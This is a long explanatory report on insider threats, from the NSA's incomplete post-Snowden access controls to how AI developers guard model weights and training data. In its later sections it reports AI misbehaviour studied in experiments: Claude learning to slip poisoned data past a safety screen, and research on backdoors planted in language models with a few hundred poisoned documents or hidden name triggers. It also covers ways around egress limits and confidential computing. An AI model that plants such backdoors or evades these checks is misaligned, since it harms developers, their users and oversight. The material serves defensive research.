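The agency drew up 40 measures under the name Secure the Net, and its director asked for all of them to be finished by June 2015. That month the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34. Congress asked the Pentagon's inspector general to check. The auditors chose seven measures on privileged access, meaning the extra permissions that administrators have, and visited four sites in the first half of 2016. Their results appear in the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016),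 much of which is still blacked out:

| Measure | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|
| Plan for a new system of administration, with tiers of access | Done |
| Count of administrators, and removal of access that users did not need | Done |
| Two-person control over data centers and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly done |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not done effectively |
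| Fewer privileged users | Not done effectively |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done effectively |

The two measures the NSA finished largely involved writing a plan and making a count. It did much worse on the measures that would have made daily work harder.

The NSA reported a reduction in privileged users without achieving one. Before the leak, it did not know how many such users it had. It relied on a spreadsheet updated by hand, which it no longer had by the time of the audit. In the summer of 2013, it took privileged access away from some users and made them reapply with a reason. This was a sensible start, but the agency treated the resulting total as a reduction, when the auditors thought it should have been the starting point for one. The number of privileged users rose steadily afterward.

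Much the same happened with the people authorized to copy data to discs and drives, the method Snowden had used. The NSA's list of these people had been corrupted before the leak. In early 2014 the agency asked everyone who wanted this authority to apply, compared the number of applications with an earlier guess at how many people had held it, and declared that the number had fallen. It kept approving more people over the next 12 months.

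The auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. Two-person control at the door of a machine room offers limited protection if one person can open any rack while the other looks away.

The censors removed the figures, so it is uncertain whether Alexander's 90 percent cut happened. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) summarized the audit as showing that the NSA had reduced its number of administrators. That may be true, since privileged users seem to be a wider group than administrators, but the reduction would matter less if other people were gaining similar permissions.

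In its defense, the NSA told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General that it had made extensive progress in a short time while keeping a vast network running. It said it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, that no measure could eliminate insiders, and that government policy was pushing it to share more with other agencies at the same time. The auditors agreed that the risk had fallen somewhat, but they did not think speed excused the lack of a plan, which they blamed for the three failed measures. An NSA official had told them that the agency was more concerned with taking some action than with assessing specific risks.

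In October 2011, after Manning's leak, President Obama ordered every agency with classified networks, including the NSA, to set up an insider threat program, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Continuous Evaluation*. Snowden began his mass downloads nine months later.

Two-person control remained unfinished for years. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that the NSA inspector general's first unclassified report, published that year, found the agency had not properly implemented it in data centers and equipment rooms. The NSA (2018) replied that management agreed with all the recommendations and was committed to carrying them out. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2020) listed the same problem as outstanding in March 2020. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* still listed it in 2021 and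 again in 2022, almost nine years after Alexander's announcement.

The wording hardly changed from one report to the next, so readers can't tell whether most sites were failing or only a few. The *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) lists open recommendations only by number, so it is unclear whether the NSA has since fixed the problem. Ten years after Snowden borrowed colleagues' logins, the same report described a senior executive who gave an assistant the passwords to a classified account to do office chores.

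Cost is part of the explanation. Schneier warned in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person control can double what an organization spends on staff, and he thought the best defense was to need fewer trusted people. An agency that cut its administrators from 1,000 to 100 could pair all of them and still employ far fewer than before. If it announces both measures but fully carries out neither, it has to pay for two-person control without the savings from a smaller staff.

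The audits are useful mainly as evidence of whether organizations keep their security promises. The NSA had a large budget, a recent disaster and pressure from Congress, and it still reported work as complete when it was not. Inspectors discovered this only by trying the doors of the server racks. Because the NSA had not finished the work, the audits can't show how well two-person control works when an organization applies it properly.

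### Why successes are hard to see

Failures of compartmentalization lead to trials, inquiries and books, but its successes leave no evidence. A spy who can't open a file may look for something else, wait for a job with better access or give up.

The failures that become public are not a representative sample. Investigators identified Fuchs from Soviet telegrams and Hanssen from a Russian file, and without that luck both might have gone undetected. There may be other spies inside compartments that look secure, unidentified because investigators never obtained similar records about them. If so, compartments seem more successful than they are.

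The F-117 shows how hard it is to tell whether compartmentalization has stopped spies. Journalists knew by the mid-1980s that the Air Force had some kind of stealth fighter, and in 1986 a company sold a popular plastic model of it. The model had smooth curves, while the real aircraft had flat panels and sharp angles. The program had evidently kept the shape from the public for years, even though thousands of people helped to build, fly and maintain the aircraft. But the Soviet Union would have had no reason to correct a toy manufacturer, so the mistake is little evidence of what its intelligence services knew.

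Even a program that truly had no spies may owe that to chance. Suppose that 1 person in 200,000 becomes a spy in a given year, a rate that allows for many undiscovered cases. A program with 300 members would have about a 1.5 percent chance of producing a spy in ten years. It would probably have had no spies for a decade even if its members had ignored every rule about codewords and secure rooms, so no one can judge from its record which rules were worth having.

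It is more informative to compare the same spy at different levels of access, or differently protected parts of the same network. Fuchs gave away more after he gained access to more information. Schulte copied much of a CIA network but apparently did not take its better-protected Gold folder. In both cases, compartmentalization did not stop the insider from stealing, but it probably limited what he could take. Two cases are very few, however, and each comparison has other possible explanations.

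## How can access to model weights be limited when staff need the models every day?

Most people at an AI developer use its models, but few need to see the weights. When an employee asks a model to check some code, the request goes to a server, chips there use the weights to compute a reply, and a few kilobytes of text come back. The weights stay on the server, so the employee can use the model every day without having a copy of them.

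RAND based its advice on this difference between using a model and reading its weights. A developer can remove read access from almost everyone and still let all of them use the model. Some jobs are harder to accommodate, because researchers who fine-tune a model have to change its weights, researchers who study how it works may want to look at them directly, and engineers have to load the file onto new machines. Administrators rarely need to read the weights, but their privileges often let them.

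### Few copies, on servers only

At SL2, RAND recommends keeping weights on servers and off laptops, encrypting them, and logging every access. At SL3, the developer uses the servers that hold weights for nothing else and doesn't share them with a cloud company's other customers. Copying the full weights to a new data center requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

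These rules stop a researcher from leaving with a copy they once made for convenience, and they limit the damage when someone loses a laptop. Administrators of the remaining servers can still copy the weights.

When strict storage rules leave nobody a good reason to open a stray copy of the weights, a developer can also put a fake copy on a server and set an alarm for any attempt to open it. RAND includes such decoys at SL3 but notes that many experts think they don't work. An insider who knows where the real weights are has little reason to touch a decoy.

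### Narrow interfaces

At SL3, even people with authorized access cannot open the weights file directly. RAND suggests three kinds of interface (the set of requests a system accepts) that would let them work without doing so.

One option is to let staff use the model only through a few functions that the security team has checked. The function for everyday use takes text and returns text. Trusted researchers get two more functions for fine-tuning. One takes the numbers that represent an input and returns the output of the model's last layer. The other takes a signal about how that output should change and returns the change to the input that would produce it.

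Checking these functions is hard because ordinary requests can reveal weights. Suppose one step in a model computes *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* from two inputs, *a* and *b*. Sending *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 returns *w*₁, and sending *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 returns *w*₂, so two requests are enough to copy both weights. Real models are much more complicated, but in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models through the company's public interface for less than $20. That layer is only a small part of a model, but an employee with a more flexible interface might recover more.

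Another option lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights but limits how much data can leave it. RAND suggests limiting the total to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. Its example is a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher, with no more than 50 accounts. A trillion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes, so one researcher would need about 42 years to remove it, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in ten months. The quotas add up to far more than 1 percent a year, so the developer would have to enforce the total separately. Snowden's use of his colleagues' logins suggests that enforcing the total is worthwhile.

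Researchers could do the most flexible work in a closed room, where they could read the weights and run anything they wanted. The computers there would have no network connection or working USB ports, and guards would stop people from carrying phones or drives in or out. RAND considers this promising but expensive and hard to scale.

Many popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model produces its answers) don't fit any of these designs, because they give the user all the weights. A developer would have to rebuild these tools or move the people who use them into the closed room, which would put part of the burden on safety researchers.

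A narrow interface protects the weights well against researchers and engineers who have permission to use it, but poorly against people who can rewrite its code or administer the machine it runs on.

### Temporary access and two-person control

At SL3, everyone's access to the weights expires unless someone renews it. If an engineer has access only two days a month, a thief who steals the engineer's password on a random day has about a 7 percent chance of being able to reach the weights immediately. Expiry also removes old permissions from people who have changed teams. It does much less against a dishonest engineer, who can wait for the next approved session.

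Two-person control closes some of that gap. RAND would require at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and security staff to review sensitive actions before they take effect. At SL4, a change to the interface code has to wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' laptops can't propose and approve it overnight.

Two-person control can stop a lone administrator if the computer system enforces it. RAND warns about ways around it, such as a button that forces a change through or a direct route to the files. It also fails if the two people work together or if the approver doesn't read the request. Someone who receives fifty requests a day will probably stop reading them carefully, so two-person control works best for rare actions, such as sending the weights to a new data center.

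### How long does it take to copy the weights?

An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave the network, slows the copying of model weights because the file is large. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it would take about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary office speed, and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy, 2 TB | Four-bit copy, 0.5 TB |
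|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 100 gigabytes per year | 20 years | 5 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 570 years | 143 years |

The bottom two limits come from RAND's examples. The yearly limit is 5 percent of the full file, which RAND suggests for all connections at SL4. The hourly limit is for a research server at SL3.

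The column for the four-bit copy matters because a thief would probably accept a slightly worse model. Part of a model may also be useful alone, since many large models consist of sections that handle different inputs. RAND therefore advises developers who are setting a limit to assume that the valuable part is at most a tenth of the file's size. On that assumption, the yearly limit in the table gives two years of protection instead of twenty.

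Slowing down copying helps only if someone notices it before it finishes. Google took nineteen months to find Ding's first uploads. At 1 megabit per second, a thief could have copied the full 2 terabytes three times in that period. A developer that relies on monitoring should set a limit at which copying would take far longer than its monitoring has taken to detect theft in the past.

The person who manages the limit on data transfer shouldn't be able to raise it alone. At SL4, RAND proposes building the limit into the hardware, for example with cables that can't carry more data. An administrator then couldn't remove it by changing a setting, but could still replace a cable or carry out a drive, so guards and locked racks are needed to prevent that.

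Some experts told RAND that egress limits were extremely useful and would hardly interfere with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups may be right about different systems. A research server sends out little except results, but a public service sends out text all day, and a thief could hide weights in that text. If one server produces 5,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, a thief who used its entire normal output would need more than three years to remove 2 terabytes. With 100 such servers, each sending a different part of the file, it would take about 12 days. A developer with a large service therefore also has to check that the outgoing data really consists of answers to customers.

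*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes the strictest version. It is the first draft of a standard from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. The draft would keep weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks that each sit in one building, with hardware limiting how fast any data can leave. To save capacity, an enclave could remove the model's written reasoning and send out only the final answer. The draft doesn't yet set specific speed limits.

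The enclaves could make it impractical to train one model across several data centers, because any transfer above the limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. The drives would also give couriers and storage staff a chance to steal a complete copy of the weights, though it would be useless without the key.

### Splitting a key among custodians

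Encryption makes the weights unreadable without the key. The developer then has to protect a 32-byte key instead of a file of terabytes. The key is too small for an egress limit to protect, and an insider could copy it onto paper. A developer can avoid trusting any one person with the key by splitting it among several people.

The standard method comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir, who published it in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7. Someone draws a line that starts at 7 and has a randomly chosen slope, say 4:

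*y* = 7 + 4*x*

Three custodians each receive one point on the line. Their shares at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them can recover the secret, which is the line's value at *x* = 0. The custodians with 11 and 15 see that the line rises by 4 for each step, so the secret is 11 − 4 = 7. Those with 11 and 19 see a rise of 8 over two steps, which gives the same slope and the same secret.

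One custodian can't recover the key. A line through the point with *x* = 1 and *y* = 11 could have started at 7 with a slope of 4, at 3 with a slope of 8, or at any other number. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a custodian learns nothing about the key from a single share. To require three custodians instead of two, the developer uses a curve with an *x*² term, which takes three points to identify.

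This protects the key from a single custodian who is dishonest or under threat, and the third share lets the company recover the key if one custodian loses theirs. Any two custodians can still collude. Thiergart and colleagues mention split keys as one way to enforce two-person control by mathematics instead of a company rule.

However, a model can't run on scrambled weights. Whenever the model runs, someone has to reassemble the key or a hardware device has to hold it. A service that restarts servers at all hours can't wait for two custodians each time, so in practice a device would release the key to approved machines automatically. Key splitting therefore mainly protects backups, drives in transit and the decision to set up a new site. Once the weights are in a working server's memory, an administrator of that server may be able to copy them without seeing the key.

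### Confidential computing and cloud staff

Confidential computing is meant to keep administrators from reading the weights even while the model runs. The chip sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it with a key that never leaves the hardware, so an administrator who copies that memory gets scrambled data. At startup, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with another key, which the manufacturer built in. The developer's key store checks the signature and the fingerprint, and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the software is an approved version.

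This is the control most directly aimed at the staff of cloud companies. A developer that rents its machines doesn't choose or vet the people who maintain them. The developer may also depend on the same company to run the egress limit, so the limit is weak protection against that company's network engineers.

Experts told RAND almost unanimously that confidential computing should be the next major step, although it wasn't ready for large-scale use on AI chips in mid-2024. RAND adds that the protected area must resist physical attack and run only code that has been reviewed in advance and can output only the model's response. The people who write and approve that code would then pose the greatest insider risk.

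The chips' protection was still incomplete in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell, a leading AI chip, the protection depends partly on the server's main processor, and that manufacturers don't promise to stop physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack that extracts secret keys from Intel's and AMD's versions of the technology, using equipment that costs less than $1,000 and attaches to a server's memory. A technician with a reason to open the server might be able to attach such a device.

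A subtler weakness is that an attacker may leak the weights by combining approved operations. For example, one operation might rearrange numbers and another might send out results, and each could pass review alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip could check the order of operations as well as each operation, but commercial chips don't yet do this.

### Five levels of staff in the SL5 standard

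Even with all these controls, a few people could still steal the weights, so both RAND and the SL5 Task Force also want developers to check their staff. At SL3, RAND wants every employee to pass a background check, and those with access to weights or sensitive systems to undergo extensive screening every six months. At SL4, it suggests a program modeled on the US military's program for people who handle nuclear weapons, including some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies.

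Thiergart and colleagues give every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for government clearances.

| Level | Additional vetting | Obligations in the access agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | None beyond the form and basic checks | Confidentiality; consent to monitoring |
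| SenL-3 | More thorough checks | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and with references | Two-person control; notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. A custodian must stay with a SenL-4 engineer or visiting repair technician throughout their visit. These rules would have made the alleged bugging at OpenAI much harder if the meeting room had been a secure area.

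Custodians repeat their screening every 13 months and SenL-1 staff every 18. RAND suggests screening more often, every six months, at a lower security level, though Thiergart and colleagues also want custodians monitored intensively between screenings. They don't resolve how much of this monitoring privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow, or how to screen people from other countries to an equal standard.

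The authors acknowledge that a private company can't vet people as a government can. It may ask about foreign contacts, but it can't check the answers against intelligence files. The authors think developers may need classified contracts or new laws to get government help with vetting. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but the authors note that contributors don't necessarily agree with all of it.

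### What developers have promised

Leading developers have described many of the same controls, but their binding commitments are much weaker than RAND's or the SL5 Task Force's proposals.

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes plans from October 2024 to give researchers tools that don't expose the weights, to end permanent high-level access, and to grant temporary access only after someone gives a reason and another employee approves. The company called these descriptions non-binding. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) then announced new safeguards, known as ASL-3, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said they included two-person authorization for access to weights, along with early versions of egress limits.

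OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to the storage for its research weights required approval from more than one person, and that its research network could send data only to approved destinations. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework calls for strong security controls on models above a certain level of capability. It sets no maximum for the number of people with access or the rate of outgoing data, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company complies.

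The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders, so a model dangerous enough to warrant it could still have little protection against Google's own staff. The framework recommends these levels for the whole industry because protecting one company's model does less good if equally capable ones remain easy to steal.

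### The dispute over "sophisticated insiders"

In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders it promised to guard against. Its earlier policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. From May 14, it excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders whom a state had compromised, according to Anthropic's log.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined a "sophisticated insider" as anyone who had permanent access to systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access. The term was misleading because it referred to access rather than skill, so a junior engineer who could request an hour on such a system would count. The company still promised strong protection against other employees and corporate spies. Its promise no longer covered sophisticated insiders, the people best placed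 to steal the weights, although measures such as two-person authorization applied to them.

A critic outside the company later argued that Anthropic was probably breaking even this narrower policy. Its models run in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where some employees and executives can reach the machines. The critic thought that a moderately skilled team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights. The critic also argued that the promise to resist corporate spies had to cover these people, since most readers would not call another company's staff Anthropic's "insiders".

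An Anthropic employee first replied that this threat was outside the policy. After some discussion, the employee said they had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights. On that reading, cloud staff who can merely reach the machines are among the attackers Anthropic promised to stop. The employee believed the company was well protected against them but admitted not knowing all the details. They added that the main concern with models of that generation was small groups of terrorists, and that they would press for clearer wording.

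Another participant defended the cloud companies. Amazon, for example, designs its servers so that no employee can read a customer's data, whatever their privileges, and an outside audit found no gaps in that claim. The critic replied that such designs fail against someone with unlimited time to tamper with the hardware.

The critic was right about the wording. The definition was based on access to systems, so it could include thousands of people at other companies, while the employee had in mind a much smaller group with permission to use the weights. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic was breaking its promise, because that depends on how well particular servers resist a physical attack, and neither side published evidence on this. The exchange shows that a promise to stop "insiders" means little until the developer defines who they are.

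Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has changed a great deal since then. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, but the plan doesn't specify which insiders these should stop. For models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, the company also plans to collect logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behavior by employees and AI systems.

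The recommendations for the industry go much further. They call for preventing even malicious insiders with the highest access from getting significant help in causing a catastrophe, which would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". They also call for security against theft at roughly SL4. But Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

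Anthropic has promised to look for insider threats in its logs, which may well help, but it has made a stronger standard of protection against them depend on what its competitors do. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, approved of what the policy says about insiders and SL4, and took it to mean that security must now protect against insiders. That reading overstates the company's own obligations.

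### Legal duties in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how a developer can meet this duty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

The code is more specific about insiders than the companies' own policies are. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and insiders must be among them. An appendix lists measures that closely resemble RAND's: a register of every place that holds weights, encryption, hardened interfaces with limits on output, direct access for as few people as possible, background checks, and confidential computing where appropriate. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same goals. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable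 than one the public can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The law doesn't prescribe specific controls, but a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a reason to promise only what they are sure they can do. Anthropic keeps its commitments under such laws in documents separate from its voluntary policy, so failing to follow that policy wouldn't necessarily break the law.

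The two sets of rules also differ in what a developer must report after a theft. Under the European code, a signatory has five days to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious security breach, including theft of the weights. SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. If an employee copied a leading model and sold it abroad, the developer might have no duty under that part of the California law to tell anyone.

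## How can training data be protected from theft and tampering by staff?

Training data is harder to lock down than model weights because people have to read and change it to improve the model, whereas almost nobody has to open the weights file. One team collects web pages, another buys licensed books, contractors write examples, and engineers delete duplicates, adjust filters and build new reinforcement learning tasks. The collection changes daily, and much of it comes from other companies. Insiders might copy the data or alter it, and measures against copying often do little to prevent alteration.

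### Which data is worth stealing?

Although most of the collection is public or for sale, a rival would find some of it hard to replace:

| Kind of data | Could a rival get it elsewhere? | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Web text and public code | Mostly yes | Little beyond the cost of collecting it |
| Licensed books, news and images | Yes, by paying | A saved fee, with a legal risk attached |
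| Human-written examples and ratings | Only by paying experts to do the work again | Months of specialists' labor |
| Reinforcement learning tasks | Partly | Problems together with the programs that score the answers |
| Users' conversations | No | Private information, and a record of what people ask models to do |
| Filtering recipes | No | The rules for what to keep and in what proportions |

A reinforcement learning task for coding might consist of a broken program, a sealed computer environment to repair it in, and hidden tests that check whether the repair works. A rival with all three could start training on the task immediately.

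The most valuable parts of the training data are small enough to copy quickly. Suppose contractors have written 100,000 examples of about 2,000 tokens each. At four bytes a token, that is 800 megabytes, which would take less than two hours to copy under an egress limit of 1 megabit per second. Copying 2 terabytes of model weights under the same limit would take half a year. A filtering recipe might be only a few pages long. Egress limits therefore protect public web text, which needs little protection, much better than the material a rival would want.

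The people who read users' conversations may not work for the developer. In a proposed class action, two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI lets outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The claim is about privacy rather than theft, but if it is true, staff at those companies could leak what they read.

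### Leaks at data suppliers

In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, kept instructions for its work with Meta, Google and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. Reporters read thousands of pages, some marked confidential, and found lists of contractors with their private email addresses. Scale said it would investigate, and it turned off public sharing.

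This was an insider problem caused by carelessness. Staff had apparently chosen the setting to make it easy to give instructions to a large and changing workforce, and nobody is known to have used the documents to do harm. Outsiders could also edit some of the documents, which is arguably worse than being able to read them, because someone could have changed the instructions and led honest contractors to write examples that followed the wrong rules.

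In 2026, outsiders breached Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for several leading developers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a hacking group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI services. The code collected passwords and keys from the computers that ran it. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have up to 4 terabytes of Mercor's data.

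According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the poisoned versions of LiteLLM were available for only about 40 minutes. Court filings and the hackers' own claims indicate that the hackers took 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents from Mercor. Mercor's customers worried that the hackers had also learned how the companies select data, how they tell contractors to label it, and what they were training their models to do. Documents with that information would take up a tiny fraction of the roughly 4 terabytes, so the total size is a poor guide to what the customers lost.

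Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that by July Mercor was discussing a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the previous October, and still counted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its customers. If those talks are any guide, a breach is unlikely to do a supplier severe commercial harm, and developers that want better security will probably have to write it into their contracts.

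A developer can also divide the work among several suppliers and tell each one only what it needs for its own part. The developer then has more contracts to manage, and the data will probably be less consistent. Dividing the work doesn't help much if every rival uses the same few suppliers, because a single breach can then expose several developers. Narrow permissions inside the supplier would also limit what hackers can reach with a stolen password.

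### Tampering at ByteDance and xAI

The best-known sabotage case at an AI developer involved training runs rather than data. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and said in October that the intern had maliciously interfered with model training in a research project. The company denied rumors that the interference had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial models were unharmed. In November it sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The intern reportedly denied the accusation.

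According to unconfirmed online accounts, colleagues searched for bugs without realizing that someone was causing the failures. If ByteDance's account is right, the case suggests that even an intern who shares computers and files with a research team may be able to disrupt the whole team's work.

At xAI, someone altered the instructions that the company adds to every conversation with its chatbot, Grok. The first known change, in February 2025, told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior engineer said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that it said had bypassed its review process, but did not name the person responsible.

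xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock. A review rule evidently existed before May, but the system let someone bypass it.

Neither change to Grok affected its training data or weights. Users noticed the odd answers within hours or days, and xAI could undo each change by restoring a few lines of text. An insider who poisoned the training data could cause a problem that is much harder to find, because the model might behave normally until its input contained a particular word or phrase. Researchers call such a hidden behavior a backdoor and the word or phrase a trigger.

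### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor take?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models fairly safe from a single insider. For example, controlling 0.1% of a dataset of 260 billion tokens would take about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on far more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each one contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. They then tested whether the trained model produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared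 in its input.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter models.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and the amount of clean data hardly mattered. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned one, so routine testing would probably have missed the backdoor.

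These results make a lone insider more worrying, because one person could write a few hundred documents. Souly and colleagues point out that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. But producing gibberish is a very simple behavior, and a subtler one may take more examples. The largest leading models also have hundreds of times as many parameters as any the team trained from scratch. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

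### Why screening can miss poisoned data

Developers screen training data for harmful content, often with another model. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested a screen similar to the company's own. They told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave, and let it practice against the screen. After enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The test was deliberately one-sided, and the screen is only one of Anthropic's several defenses. An outsider would rarely get to practice like this, but an employee with access to the screening tool might, so it makes sense to keep the tool away from the people whose data it checks.

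Checking each batch of data separately can also fail because poisoned data may have little effect until it is combined with clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), by Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the trained model answered in German 72 percent of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

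Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. When every example includes both Michael and a list of numbers, training tends to link the German to listing numbers, so it doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. When the data also includes many lists without Michael or the hidden influence of German, only the name can explain the difference. The effect needed a trigger and a minimum number of poisoned examples, and the team found it only in small models and constructed datasets. It also appeared in an image classifier and, more weakly, with a form of misbehavior.

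This seems to conflict with the finding that clean data hardly matters, but Souly and colleagues always matched their poisoned fine-tuning examples with an equal number of clean refusals, so their mixtures may already have contained the contrast.

The German experiment suggests that if a developer divides its data into compartments and each team tests only its own, every batch could pass even though the combined data contains a backdoor. A person or program with broader access than any of the teams therefore has to test a model trained on the combined data.

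Deleting tampered data and retraining doesn't guarantee that the model will be fixed. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind studied unwanted habits that Gemini had picked up in fine-tuning, such as confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the habit, but deleting the prompts did not. Nobody had planted these habits, but a developer that deletes a saboteur's examples and retrains could also find that the unwanted behavior remains.

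IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a program for several years on finding and removing backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, calls complete removal an unsolved problem. Methods that looked for statistical oddities in the weights worked best on small models. Working backward to find the trigger was more successful but took much more computation, and large language models had so many possible triggers that the traditional methods were impractical. Developers therefore have good reason to stop a bad change to the data before training begins.

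### Why dividing access does less against tampering

A contractor who submits training examples through a web form and can't see anyone else's can steal only their own work. This compartmentalization is nearly perfect against theft, but it doesn't stop tampering, because every example the contractor submits may end up in the model.

Suppose 2,000 people can each read and change all of a developer's training data, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year (an invented rate) of misusing that access. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 3.9 percent. If the developer splits the data into ten equal compartments, each accessible to a different 200 people, a thief gets only a tenth of the data, and the expected share stolen per year falls to about 0.4 percent. A saboteur can also alter only a tenth of the data, but the model trains on all ten compartments, so the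 chance that it trains on altered data is still 3.9 percent.

Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that poison doesn't have to make up a large share of the training data, which limits the value of confining a saboteur to a tenth of it. Compartments help when they feed different models, and they can keep a person who writes examples away from the filters and scoring programs. Otherwise the developer has to reduce the number of people who can change the data on their own. With 200 such people instead of 2,000, the chance falls to 0.4 percent.

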